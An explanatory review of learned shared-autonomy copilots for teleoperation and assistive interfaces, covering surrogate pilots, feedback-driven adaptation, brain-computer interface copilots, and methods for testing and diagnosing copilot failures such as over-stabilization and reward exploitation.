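*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, by Sha and colleagues, builds its surrogate directly from recordings of a person controlling a robot arm. The researchers record less than five minutes for each task, including any failed attempts. They don't need an expert to handicap, or someone to write down how pilots behave, as Backman and colleagues' surrogate requires.

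When the surrogate needs a command, it searches the recordings for similar ones. The distance between two commands is

$$d(a,a')=w_1\lVert p-p'\rVert+w_2\,\angle(q,q')+w_3\,|u-u'|$$

where $p$ is the gripper's target position, $q$ its target orientation and $u$ how far it should open. Sha and colleagues choose the weights that best predict the recorded data. The program finds the $k$ closest examples (its *nearest neighbours*) and picks one at random, with closer examples exponentially more likely. If three examples lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3, for instance, it might pick them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

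It then replays a *chunk* of 5 to 15 consecutive commands from that point in the recording. If it searched again at every step, it could switch constantly between copying someone who approached from the left and someone who approached from the right.

A cloned network produces some command in any situation, however unfamiliar. The nearest-neighbour pilot instead starts from commands that a person really gave, which keeps it closer to human behaviour when the copilot moves the arm somewhere new. But five minutes of recordings cover few situations, so Sha and colleagues add noise whose strength rises and falls:

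$$z_t=0.8\,z_{t-1}+0.2\,b_t$$

At each step, $b_t$ is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The program adds random disturbances, scaled by $z_t$, to the command. Starting from zero, three ones in a row raise $z_t$ to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49, and a zero then lowers it to 0.39. Over a long run, $z_t$ averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the noise is rarely off for long. The disturbances are equally likely to push in either direction, so any systematic human error has to come from the recordings.

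The recordings also help calibrate the simulator. Sha and colleagues adjust its motor control, friction and the objects' centres of mass until the simulated arm moves like the real one. The arm has to yield slightly when parts touch, like a spring with a damper. They set the simulated spring's stiffness to 200 newtons per metre, although the real controller's setting is 1,000, because they were matching the arm's movement rather than its settings. During training, the simulator varies these control settings by up to 5% and adds errors of about 2 millimetres to the measured positions of the parts, so that the copilot doesn't rely on exact values.

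The copilot then trains with PPO on 128 simulated robots in parallel. It learns a correction to the surrogate's commands, using the sparse success reward and goal-agnostic penalties described earlier, and transfers to the real arm without further training.

### Gears, nuts and pegs

Sha and colleagues tested the copilot on three assembly tasks with less than a millimetre of clearance. Participants moved a small replica arm, and the real arm followed. Twelve novices did either gear meshing or peg insertion, while four experienced operators threaded a nut onto a bolt. All 16 were male students aged 20 to 30. They practised for five minutes, then alternated between direct control and the copilot. With each method, they made ten attempts at gear meshing, eight at peg insertion or five at nut threading.

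Participants succeeded more often and generally finished faster with the copilot, and they reported less effort and more satisfaction. On nut threading, success improved by up to 30%. Sha and colleagues' project page shows larger gains for what appear to be individual participants, including an increase on nut threading from two successes in five attempts (40%) to five in five (100%). Average times fell from 16.4 to 10.9 seconds in the gear example and from 26.0 to 18.1 seconds in the peg example.

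The copilot helped differently on each task. It kept the nut aligned with the bolt and amplified the operator's turns. With the gears, it completed the insertion and made the small rotations needed to mesh the teeth. With the peg, it centred the gripper overhead but let the operator decide when to close the gripper.

The novices who meshed gears also tried a copilot trained with a cloned pilot. They succeeded more often and finished faster with the copilot trained with the nearest-neighbour pilot, and they felt that it understood their intent better. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of simulated pilot matters to real users, although it covers only one task.

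The study had no placebo. Participants knew which method they were using and had been told that the copilot would complete insertions or amplify their rotations, which may have influenced their ratings. They were also instructed to make only coarse movements when the copilot was on. Their behaviour with the copilot therefore probably differed from their ordinary direct control, although the surrogate assumes the two are the same. The copilot still helped them, so it seems to tolerate some change in behaviour.

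Sha and colleagues then used the recorded gear attempts to train robots to do the task alone. Each robot learned from camera images to imitate attempts made under either direct or assisted control, then tried the task 20 times.

| Training data | Grasped the gear | Inserted the gear |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control, same number of attempts | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Assisted control, same number of attempts | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
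| Direct control, same number of successes | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Assisted control, same number of successes | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The assisted recordings were better even when both sets contained 34 successful demonstrations. Sha and colleagues explain that people working alone make large corrections and sudden recoveries, which are hard to imitate. The gap of nine insertions to none is unlikely to be due to chance in the 20 tests, but the result could still vary if they repeated the training. The assisted recordings also contain the copilot's skill, so these robots partly learned from a program that had already practised in simulation.

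### Pilots the copilot has not met

Sha and colleagues also tested their copilots with five surrogate pilots in simulation. They built an expert pilot by imitating 2,000 successful attempts made with their own copilot, then made a lagging version and a noisy version of it. The other two were a cloned imitation pilot and the nearest-neighbour pilot. Each cell in the table gives scores for gears, pegs and nuts, in that order, averaged over 1,000 attempts.

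| Pilot | No copilot | Guided diffusion, expert data | Guided diffusion, human data | Residual, trained with imitation pilot | Residual, trained with nearest-neighbour pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging | 0.97 / 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.96 / 0.89 / 0.24 | 0.63 / 0.56 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.65 |
| Noisy | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.24 | 0.95 / 0.91 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.56 / 0.00 | 0.91 / 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.92 / 0.69 |
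| Expert | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.90 / 0.28 | 0.62 / 0.53 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.84 / 0.71 / 0.03 | 0.94 / 0.89 / 0.34 | 0.63 / 0.52 / 0.01 | 0.70 / 0.40 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.83 / 0.21 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.87 / 0.85 / 0.16 | 0.95 / 0.90 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.55 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.46 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.81 |

The scores measure progress, not success rates. For gears and pegs, a score of 0 means the gripper finished at least 15 centimetres from its target. Stopping a centimetre short still scores 0.93, so differences of a few hundredths can matter. For the nut, the score falls from 1 to 0 as the remaining rotation grows from 0 to 90 degrees.

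The copilot trained with the nearest-neighbour pilot improved 12 of the 15 scores and slightly lowered the other three, all for pilots that were already very good at gears or pegs. Its weakest result was on nut threading with the imitation pilot, where it scored 0.21, equivalent to an average of 71 degrees left to turn. That was still better than the 0.03 the imitation pilot scored alone, but well below the 0.81 the copilot scored with its own training pilot. Sha and colleagues write that this copilot lost the least performance when the pilot changed, but on the nut its scores varied far more than those of the other copilots, which were low with every pilot.

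The copilot trained with the imitation pilot made even that pilot perform worse on all three tasks. It had too few successes to learn from, so it learned to earn the goal-agnostic rewards instead. A surrogate pilot therefore has to be capable enough to complete the task during training with some help. Schaff and Walter could still train a useful copilot with very weak imitation pilots because their method didn't depend on a reward for landing.

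The guided-diffusion copilots generate actions as in the diffusion methods above, but steer each denoising step towards the pilot's command. On gears and pegs, the version trained on expert data scored almost the same with every pilot, which suggests that the pilot had little influence. On the nut, it never scored above 0.34. The expert pilot, trained on the same data, scored 0.61 alone but only 0.28 with this copilot. Steering can evidently disrupt a precise movement even when the pilot and copilot have learned the same skill. With the imitation pilot, this version beat the residual copilot on pegs (0.89 to 0.83) and nuts (0.34 to 0.21). The version trained on human data lowered every pilot's score on every task.

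A copilot should be tested with pilots that it did not train with and that were developed independently of it. Here, the expert pilot learned from the successful attempts of the copilot under test, and the lagging and noisy pilots are based on that expert, so all three may give commands that suit the copilot unusually well. The imitation pilot does not have this advantage, and it produced the lowest score. A stricter test would use another nearest-neighbour pilot built from recordings of different people, preferably made while they were using the copilot.

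## Limiting the training time asked of real users

The 100 million steps that trained Schaff and Walter's residual copilot would take one person about 556 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. Reddy and colleagues trained the value-threshold copilot in far less time, using 236 to 800 attempts by simulated pilots, depending on the pilot. Each attempt lasts at most 20 seconds, so the same training would take a person at most 1.3 to 4.4 hours. A patient volunteer could manage that, but it is a lot to ask of someone with limited strength before the copilot becomes useful.

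The gap in hours exaggerates the difference between the two methods. The residual copilot had to learn continuous controls, and the value-threshold copilot's simulated pilots still missed most of their landings after training.

Training from demonstrations can require no time from the user. McMahan and colleagues trained an expert program for up to 3 million steps, recorded 10 million state-action pairs from it, and trained their diffusion copilot on the recordings. The whole pipeline took about 48 hours on a workstation with one graphics card. The recordings alone amount to 56 hours of expert flying at Lunar Lander's speed, so this approach needs a simulator and an expert program. The expert also had to practise from randomized starting states, because otherwise its value estimates were poor in unfamiliar situations. Randomizing the starting state is easy in a simulator but hard on a real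 machine.

### Moving the work away from the user

In their studies with people, Reddy and colleagues reduced the time needed from each user to minutes by *pretraining* the copilot without a pilot, then *fine-tuning* it (training it further) on each participant's data. Each Lunar Lander participant flew 80 attempts, including practice and unassisted ones, in less than 27 minutes. Each quadrotor participant flew 42 attempts of up to 30 seconds, or at most 21 minutes in total.

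Pretraining assumes that much of the skill doesn't depend on the pilot. Keeping a craft upright is such a skill, but a copilot pretrained only on the command "do nothing" has not been trained to interpret the other five commands. Training on those commands mattered for the thruster-only pilot but not for the lagging one. Reddy and colleagues did not test people with a copilot that stopped learning after pretraining, so it is unclear how much their participants gained from fine-tuning.

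Dense goal-agnostic reward can also reduce the number of training attempts a user must make, if its penalties suit the user's task. Over 800 attempts, the copilot receives only 800 signals of whether the landing succeeded, but up to 800,000 scores for speed and tilt.

Off-policy learning saves time by reusing old records, which assumes that they still describe the user. Systems differ in how long they keep these records. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) kept only the latest 500 interactions in one test of a typing interface, while *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) never discarded any data from the users of its robot arm. Keeping only recent data removes the influence of a user's old habits sooner but leaves less data to learn from.

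A surrogate pilot fitted to a small set of recordings can replace the user for nearly all of training. The nearest-neighbour pilot needed less than five minutes of recordings per task. For Lunar Lander, Schaff and Walter report collecting 100 attempts from nine novices, which is at most 33 minutes of play if they mean 100 in total, or at most five hours if they mean 100 each. Later users don't need to spend any time on training if they fly enough like the people in the recordings.

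### Learning from the person who uses the system

Some systems instead keep learning from their actual user. Gao and colleagues' X2T and Chen and colleagues' ASHA learn from simple feedback, while *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) uses none. All three are closer to interfaces than to copilots because, in their main experiments, the user has no good steering command for the system to correct, so the system has to learn what a raw signal means.

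| | Gao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Reddy, Levine and Dragan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input signal | Webcam images of the eyes | Webcam images of the eyes | A mouse whose directions are rotated by an unknown angle |
| Task | Select words from eight buttons | Press switches or reach bottles with a simulated robot arm | Move a cursor to a target |
| Feedback | A backspace after a wrong word | A success-or-failure button after each attempt | None |
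| Participants | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Interaction | 250 selections with the old interface, then 250 with X2T, at about 4 seconds each | 50 attempts per task (about 11 minutes), after 6 or 8 calibration videos | At most 300 attempts, in under 30 minutes |
| Result | More accurate selections for 10 of 12 people | First-try success of 52% against 41% without adaptation (switches) and 74% against 65% (bottles) | Much closer to the target than with random rotations |

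X2T receives feedback much more often than a Lunar Lander copilot does. An X2T user judges every selection, about 15 a minute. An ASHA user gives feedback four or five times a minute, each time covering up to 200 steps. In Lunar Lander, feedback can come as few as three times a minute, each time covering up to 1,000 steps.

### Backspaces as feedback

X2T builds on an existing gaze tracker, $\pi_0$, which assigns each button $a$ a probability given the eye image $x$. A second network learns from the user's backspaces to predict whether the user will keep the selected word ($r=1$). X2T multiplies the two:

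$$\pi(a\mid x)\;\propto\;p(r=1\mid x,a)\;\pi_0(a\mid x)$$

Suppose the tracker gives 60% to the bottom button and 40% to its neighbour. After similar images, the user has usually deleted the bottom button's word, so the network estimates a 20% chance of acceptance for the bottom button and 80% for the neighbour. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, so X2T now gives the neighbour 73%, and the user has corrected the tracker without repeating its calibration.

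The old tracker became less accurate during the study session, possibly because people moved their heads or the light changed. X2T stayed about as accurate as it was at the start, so much of its benefit came from preventing this decline.

The participants also adapted to X2T. When Gao and colleagues trained X2T on replayed eye images from people using the old tracker, it performed worse than it had on images from people using X2T live. Recordings of unassisted behaviour may therefore underestimate how well a person and an adaptive system can eventually work together.

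This kind of adaptation can be highly specific to one user. Gao and colleagues trained X2T separately on recorded handwriting from four writers, with artificial distortion added. It recognized between 46% and 99.5% of characters from the writer it had trained on, but at most 6% from the others. Random guessing among the 27 characters would score 3.7%. A new user would have to start again from the default interface.

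Gao and colleagues also used handwriting data from 60 people to test the effect of pretraining. Pretraining improved accuracy at first but made little difference once X2T had collected enough new data. The default interface's predictions remained useful throughout.

### Learning more from one success

Pretraining matters much more for ASHA, which has to control seven joints. Without a user present, Chen and colleagues first train the simulated arm to press any of five switches or reach either of two bottles. A network learns to summarize each behaviour in three numbers. When the user arrives, the system only has to learn to map the user's gaze to those three numbers, instead of to a force for every joint at every step. This pretraining took 1 million steps for the switches and about 3 million for the bottles. At the speed of the user study, that would take roughly 18 hours for the switches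 and 57 hours for the bottles.

ASHA also uses each success to reinterpret earlier failures. If the arm fails three times and presses the right switch on the fourth attempt, that success identifies the switch the user wanted. The program then computes what the pretrained policy would have done at every moment of all four attempts, and trains the gaze network to produce those actions. One press of the success button can therefore provide up to 800 corrected steps.

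With simulated users, the full method pressed the right switch in 83% of attempts. Without the reinterpreted failures, it succeeded in 54%, and a standard algorithm learning from scratch never succeeded in 100 attempts. For the bottles, the success rates were 79%, 55% and 0%.

ASHA assumes that people keep trying the same task until they succeed. If someone gave up on the left switch and pressed the right one instead, ASHA would learn the wrong meaning for all the earlier gazes. In the user studies, the program moved on after five failures and learned nothing from them, so ASHA learned least from the signals it interpreted worst. Users reached this limit in 20% of switch tasks and 6% of bottle tasks across all the methods tested.

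Designers also have to describe the possible tasks before pretraining, with a reward for each and a way to determine the goal from the final state. ASHA learned to press a switch that was missing from the calibration videos, but pretraining had included that switch. ASHA therefore depends on a goal representation, though it does not need a formula for how gaze relates to goals.

Most people succeeded more often with ASHA, but the questionnaire gives little evidence that they noticed. Chen and colleagues write that users felt more in control. The average ratings favoured ASHA, at 4.0 against 3.0 out of 7 for the bottles and 3.6 against 3.1 for the switches, but neither difference was statistically significant. One participant couldn't get the arm to go to the switches on the left, even by looking at different corners of the screen.

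### Learning without any feedback

*First Contact* starts from the idea that people give less random commands when an interface is intuitive. The system scores an interface by *mutual information*, which measures how much the machine's movement reveals about the user's command. If $x_t$ is the command and the machine moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the score is

$$I=H(x_t)-H(x_t\mid s_t,s_{t+1})$$

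where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a user commands left and right equally often, so $H(x_t)$ is 1 bit. If the cursor's movement always reveals the command, no uncertainty remains and the score is 1 bit. If each movement identifies the command only 80% of the time, 0.72 bits remain and the score falls to 0.28.

The system tries one interface for ten attempts, estimates its score, and uses the scores so far to choose the next interface. In the cursor study, the system had to learn only the angle of rotation. For most participants, it settled near either 0 or 180 degrees. The formula explains the 180-degree result, because a consistently reversed mouse reveals the command just as well as a normal one. People can get used to a reversed mouse, but they probably would not have chosen it.

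In a harder test, the first author played Lunar Lander using hand gestures. After 200 attempts, they could usually avoid crashing and occasionally landed. This interface had only eight adjustable parameters, the most in any of the experiments, compared with more than 5,000 in the value-threshold copilot's small network. Reddy, Levine and Dragan attribute this limit on parameters to the length of a user study and the amount of data their search algorithm needs.

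The score can also penalize a useful copilot. In recordings from the earlier value-threshold study, better flying went with lower scores. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the pilot's commands. This reduced each command's influence on the next moment but gave the pilot more influence over where the craft ended up. The correlation became positive only when commands were compared with the state at the end of the attempt. A designer without access to the true reward would have to know in advance which timescale matters to the user.

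Removing the feedback also brings back an assumption about how users behave. Reddy, Levine and Dragan acknowledge that their score implicitly models users as noisily rational, since it treats random commands as a sign of a confusing interface. But someone with a tremor may give noisy commands even with a good interface.

### Wrong feedback and tired users

People made few mistakes when giving simple feedback. X2T users correctly deleted or kept the word in 98.6% of interactions. ASHA users' button presses agreed with an automatic check in 98% of attempts, although the program supplied the feedback when time ran out.

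Gao and colleagues tested X2T with less accurate feedback by replaying the gaze data and reversing each verdict with a fixed probability. X2T still outperformed the old tracker over a wide range of error rates, and did worse only when half of the verdicts were wrong. If a user makes random errors 30% of the time, a right word is still kept in 70% of cases and a wrong one in 30%. The network can learn from this difference, though it needs more examples.

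This result applies only to independent errors. If a user never deleted a particular wrong word, X2T would learn to keep selecting it. Chen and colleagues did not measure how wrong feedback affects ASHA, where one mistaken "success" could be more damaging because the program would treat the wrong switch as the goal and use it to relabel every earlier failed attempt.

Fatigue is a bigger gap in the evidence. The X2T, ASHA and *First Contact* studies varied the order of the conditions so that tiredness would not favour one system, but none of them measured its effect on learning. A tired user might give weaker signals or stop correcting mistakes. Participants in the X2T and ASHA studies were 21 years old on average, and neither paper reports that they had motor impairments.

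### Brain–computer interfaces with copilots

Gao and colleagues also tested X2T with one person who had an implant that records electrical activity from the surface of the brain. They occasionally paused the sessions because the participant became tired. With four buttons, X2T selected the intended one 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for an older decoder on the same signals. The older decoder never chose the top button. To save time, however, the researchers had a program generate the backspaces, and X2T had already trained on 2,913 records from two earlier sessions. The test therefore shows that recent data can repair an outdated decoder, but not whether this person could have trained the system with their own feedback.

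*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee et al., 2025) describes an interface that uses scalp electrodes instead of an implant. A decoder turns the brain signals into movement, and AI copilots help control a computer cursor or robot arm. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), the rate at which people reached cursor targets rose 2.1-fold in healthy participants and 3.9-fold in a participant with paralysis. That participant also succeeded in 93% of attempts to move blocks with the robot arm, a task they could not complete without the copilot.

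These copilots infer the user's goal. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a system that infers what the user intends and helps complete the task. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* explains that many everyday actions have a goal and follow predictable patterns. This makes goal inference attractive when the user's signal is very weak. If only a few blocks are within reach, even a poor signal may be enough to tell which one the person wants. The results are therefore evidence for copilots in general, but not for omitting goal inference.

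The system also keeps adjusting its decoder during use and, like X2T, aims to follow changes in the user's signals. The study included only three healthy people and one with paralysis, and an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) called it a preliminary proof of concept. The X2T implant test and Zhou and colleagues' trial with a man with quadriplegia also had one motor-impaired participant each. These are too few participants to establish how much training such users can tolerate, or how well a copilot would follow their signals from day to day.

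## Testing a copilot and diagnosing its failures

People get better at a game as they play it, and they may try harder when they think they have help. A study of a copilot has to separate both effects from the effect of the assistance. It should also record how each attempt ended, because two copilots with the same success rate can fail in different ways.

### A test procedure

Before the study, researchers should list every way an attempt can end. A Lunar Lander flight can end in a landing at the site, a landing elsewhere, a crash, an exit from the screen or a timeout. Merging these outcomes loses information. For example, Yoneda and colleagues count leaving the screen as a crash. In Lunar Reacher, where targets often lie near the edge, even their expert program "crashed" in 44% of attempts when flying alone. They suspect that stronger correction did not reliably lower the crash rate because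 of overshooting. The rate therefore mixes poor aim with poor stability, which need different fixes.

Each participant should fly with the copilot and with a placebo that passes every command through unchanged, under neutral labels such as A and B. Ideally, the experimenter in the room doesn't know which is which. Participants also need practice with both. If they practise only with A and B, and never alone, they have no flights they know were unassisted, which makes the placebo harder to recognise.

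Half of the participants should start with the copilot and half with the placebo. Suppose people land in 30% of attempts at first and 40% after practice, and the copilot adds 20 points. Those who start with the placebo go from 30% to 60%, an apparent gain of 30 points. Those who start with the copilot score 50% with it and then 40% without it, an apparent gain of 10 points. Averaging the two gains gives the correct 20 points.

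This correction fails if assisted flights teach people less than unassisted ones. If people who start with the copilot learn nothing from those flights, they score 30% with the placebo. Their apparent gain is 20 points, and the average gain across the two orders becomes 25 points, so researchers should also report the results separately for each order.

The participants should include skilled pilots, whose performance has the most room to fall, and they need more attempts than novices. A copilot might lower a pilot's chance of landing from 100% to 93%, as the always-active copilot of McMahan and colleagues did with a simulated expert. The pilot would still have about a 23% chance of landing every time in 20 attempts, so a short test could easily miss the harm. With 90 attempts, that chance falls below 0.2%.

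Questionnaires should ask separately about feelings that a single rating would combine. McMahan and colleagues asked participants how much in control they felt and, separately, how much their inputs affected the craft's path, because a novice may not feel in control even when flying alone. Researchers also need to ask about trust directly, since it doesn't always increase with performance. Song and colleagues' participants spent half as much time steering with assistance, but they trusted it less.

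### Why scores from different papers are not comparable

Yoneda and colleagues and McMahan and colleagues both tested a diffusion copilot with people playing Lunar Lander, and their results look very different.

| | Yoneda and colleagues | McMahan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 | 8, all new to the game |
| Test attempts per person in each condition | 10, after 10 for practice | 90 |
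| Landing site | Anywhere in a continuous range | One of nine places |
| Time limit | 1,000 steps | 30 seconds (1,500 steps at 50 frames per second) |
| Success alone | 1.8% | 14.0% |
| Success with the copilot | 32.4% | 68.2% |
| Crashes and exits with the copilot | 61.2% | 3.6% |

The copilots may have had different settings. McMahan and colleagues used a forward diffusion ratio $\rho$ of 0.2, while Yoneda and colleagues used 0.4 in their simulated Lunar Lander tests. But the unassisted scores also differ by a factor of eight, and that difference must come from the participants' skill, their practice or the game itself, because no copilot was involved.

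Comparing improvements instead of final scores doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking depends on how improvement is measured. Success rose by more percentage points in McMahan and colleagues' study (54) than in Yoneda and colleagues' (31), but it rose by a smaller factor, about fivefold compared with 18-fold.

The participants in the two studies also failed in different ways. With the copilot, about 90% of the failures in Yoneda and colleagues' study were crashes or exits from the screen, so those participants still needed help to stay in the air. In McMahan and colleagues' study, the figure was 11%. Most failures there were timeouts and landings in the wrong place, so the participants mostly needed to get the craft down at the right site.

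Simulated pilots do not provide a common standard either, because their success rates differ between papers. A lagging pilot flying Lunar Lander alone succeeds in 15% of attempts in Reddy and colleagues' paper, 21% in Yoneda and colleagues', 39% in Schaff and Walter's, 40% in Sun and colleagues' and 61% in McMahan and colleagues'. Even near-optimal pilots' success rates range from 72% to 100%. To compare two copilots, researchers need the same people to fly both in the same version of the game.

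### Stabilizing without getting anywhere

A copilot can prevent crashes by stopping the pilot from doing almost anything, including completing the task. Schaff and Walter trained three copilots for their simulated drone, each with a different surrogate pilot, and tested every pairing of pilot and copilot in 1,000 attempts. Each cell gives the percentages of attempts that succeeded, crashed or did neither.

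| Copilot trained with | Lagging pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitation pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 67.6 / 23.4 / 9.0 | 77.2 / 21.2 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 90.0 / 8.2 |
| Lagging pilot | 6.0 / 0.8 / 93.2 | 0.8 / 7.5 / 91.7 | 0.5 / 18.3 / 81.2 |
| Noisy pilot | 70.0 / 20.2 / 9.8 | 91.7 / 0.2 / 8.1 | 0.4 / 75.8 / 23.8 |
| Imitation pilot | 68.6 / 20.0 / 11.4 | 86.8 / 0.2 / 13.0 | 0.3 / 0.1 / 99.6 |

The copilot trained with the lagging pilot prevented most crashes but left every pilot with few successes. Schaff and Walter attribute this to a strong stabilizing force, which the goal-agnostic reward did not discourage.

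A high rate of timeouts can result from the pilot's own limits or from the copilot. The imitation pilot rarely reached the target alone, so it predictably floated until time ran out once a copilot stopped it from crashing. People did better with that same copilot than with the placebo. The noisy pilot, however, reached the target in 77% of attempts alone but in fewer than 1% with the copilot trained with the lagging pilot, so that copilot must have been holding it back. To check for this failure, a designer should ask a pilot who can already do the task to reach a distant target with the copilot switched on.

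### Exploiting a badly chosen reward

In the same experiment, average reward was a misleading guide to which copilot best helped the pilot reach the target. For the lagging pilot, it was −0.3 with the copilot that almost never let the pilot succeed and −21 with the other two, so a designer who chose by reward would have picked the worst of the three. For the noisy pilot, the same copilot raised the average reward from −25 to −7.7 while nearly eliminating success.

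Adding a success bonus doesn't always prevent this. Suppose a robot arm earns 0.1 points per step for holding a gear above its shaft and 10 points for inserting it, which ends the attempt. If the copilot does not discount later rewards, hovering for 200 steps earns 20 points, twice as much as immediate insertion. Even with sensible bonuses, the copilot may never find the one for success, as happened with one of the assembly copilots in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*.

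The warning sign is a reward that rises during training while the success rate stays flat or falls. To catch it, the designer needs to measure success separately from the reward and log each reward term. If nearly all of the increase comes from the alignment bonus, the copilot is probably hovering.

### Steering to a plausible wrong goal

A copilot may fly smoothly to the wrong goal. With McMahan and colleagues' always-active copilot, people landed away from the flags in about one in seven attempts, though some of those flights might otherwise have crashed.

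A simple check is to send no commands and record what happens. In Yoneda and colleagues' block-pushing task, a pilot that always commanded zero never moved the block into either zone without the copilot. With the copilot, it moved the block into the pilot's zone in 41% of attempts and into the other zone in 53%. The copilot therefore supplied a destination when the pilot had given none. If a person pauses to think, the arm may commit to a zone in the meantime.

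The designer can give a simulated pilot two different goals from the same starting position, with the same random numbers. If the machine ends up in the same place both times, the pilot's commands have too little influence. The copilot may be correcting too strongly, or the commands may be too similar to distinguish the goals. The designer can compare the commands from the two runs to find out which.

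### Making a skilled pilot worse

When a copilot corrects commands that need no correction, how attempts end can show what kind of harm it does. In Yoneda and colleagues' block-pushing task, all the expert's failures with the copilot were timeouts, so the copilot slowed the expert down but never sent the block to the wrong zone. In McMahan and colleagues' Lunar Lander test, the expert crashed in only 0.3% of attempts with the always-active copilot, but about 6% ended in a timeout or a landing in the wrong place, so counting only crashes would have missed nearly all of the harm.

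In simulation, a designer can measure unnecessary corrections directly. McMahan and colleagues' imperfect pilots alternate between an expert's commands and corrupted ones, which are random or repeated, and each command is labeled as expert or corrupted. Their selective copilot, IDA, intervened more often during the corrupted periods, as it should. For a skilled pilot, it matters more how often the copilot overrides the expert's commands. The labels are imperfect because a corrupted command is sometimes a good one.

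In tests with people, nobody can label each command as right or wrong. The best available check is to have skilled people make many attempts with the copilot and many with the placebo, then compare the results.

### Meeting an unfamiliar pilot

A copilot may work well with the pilot it was trained with and poorly with someone else. In the drone experiment, the copilot trained with the noisy pilot cut that pilot's crash rate from 21% to 0.2%, but the imitation pilot still crashed in 76% of attempts with the same copilot. A cross-pilot table like Schaff and Walter's shows this kind of failure before anyone flies the real machine.

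Tests with simulated pilots can also underestimate how much a copilot helps people. Schaff and Walter's Lunar Lander copilot helped people far more than it helped the imitation pilots it trained with. Researchers therefore have to test copilots with people as well, and report each person's results because an average can hide harm to one of them. If a copilot raises success from 50% to 80% for nine people and lowers it from 50% to 10% for the tenth, the average still rises by 23 points.

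When a pilot does badly, the designer can compare that pilot's commands with those in the training data. If the pilot often sends commands that no training pilot sent in similar situations, the copilot's unfamiliarity with them is a likely cause. If not, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the pilot's goal.

### Pilots who change once they have help

Assistance can also change the pilot's commands, a limitation that Sha and colleagues acknowledge for their surrogate. A pilot who finds that the copilot always brakes before landing may stop braking. The copilot then receives an "engine off" command in situations where its training pilots would have fired the engine.

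When a pilot adapts to the copilot, performance usually drifts during a session even though the copilot stays the same, as in Backman and colleagues' drone study. Researchers can check for adaptation by comparing early and late commands in similar situations. A few unannounced placebo attempts, with the copilot switched off, help explain any change. If the pilot fails to brake in these attempts too, for example, the new habit has carried over.

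Adaptation can help, since people can also learn to give clearer commands. If it causes failures, the designer can record people using the copilot, rebuild the surrogate from those recordings and retrain the copilot. Sha and colleagues suggest updating the surrogate during use. Either way, people may adapt again to the new copilot, so one round of retraining may not be enough.

### Pilots who come to depend on the copilot

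If a copilot corrects a pilot's bad steering and the landing is safe, the pilot may conclude that the steering was right. Bragg and Brunskill, in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020), argue that assistants should often help people learn or maintain skills as well as improve immediate performance. Their algorithm, Stochastic Q Bumpers, compares the value of a person's action with that of an expert's best action. As *Proximal State Nudging* describes it, the assistant may override the person only if the gap exceeds a threshold, and larger gaps make an override more likely. People can still see the consequences of their small mistakes.

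In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava and colleagues instead estimate how much a learner could gain from practising in each situation by taking the difference between the expected reward with and without help. Suppose a driver would score 90 with help and 85 alone on a straight road, 90 and 40 in a sharp turn, and 10 and 5 in a spin. The differences are 5, 50 and 5, so the method favours the turn and treats the straight as too easy and the spin as too hard. It steers the learner towards situations where help makes a large difference, while also considering the task reward, and reduces its share of control there so that the learner can see what their actions do.

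Srivastava and colleagues tested this with 60 people in a driving simulator, 30 in a racing task and 30 in parallel parking. Everyone made two unassisted attempts, practised with one of three methods, and then made two more unassisted attempts. The methods were the new algorithm, ordinary blending in which the automation had 80% of the control, and unassisted practice. The parking group also made two attempts from an unfamiliar starting angle.

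People who practised with the new method improved more than those who practised with ordinary blending on all the racing measures, but only the difference in lap time was statistically significant, with lap times improving about five times as much. In parking, the benefit was clearest from the unfamiliar angle, where the new method's group improved more than seven times as much. These ratios are large partly because the blending group improved so little. In both tasks, learners had significantly fewer collisions during practice than those who practised alone.

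The results don't fully support Srivastava and colleagues' claim that their method resolves the trade-off between assistance and learning. In racing, unassisted practice improved lap times significantly more than the new method did, though it improved smoothness and similarity to an expert less. In parking, blending prevented more collisions during practice than the new method did. Only ten people used each method in each task, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

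The before-and-after design is still the right check for dependence, but it needs a group that practises alone, because otherwise ordinary learning can hide the harm. If people improve by 5 points after assisted practice and would have improved by 15 practising alone, the copilot has left them 10 points less skilled than they would have been, even though their scores went up. Srivastava and colleagues' experiments lasted about an hour and tested whether people learn a new skill. Repeated unassisted tests over months would be needed to check whether experienced operators lose skills they already have.

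### What a learned copilot can and cannot display

An inference system stores a probability for each goal on its list and can display these probabilities, for example as "80% left site, 20% right site". A learned copilot of the value-threshold, residual or diffusion kind has no list of goals, so it stores no such probabilities. Its network may represent information about the goal in its internal activity, but training doesn't require any part of that activity to be a probability.

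The pilot whose habitual left commands produced 99.9% confidence in the wrong site could see the mistake on the screen and object before the craft went far. With a learned copilot, the first visible sign of a mistake is usually the steering itself.

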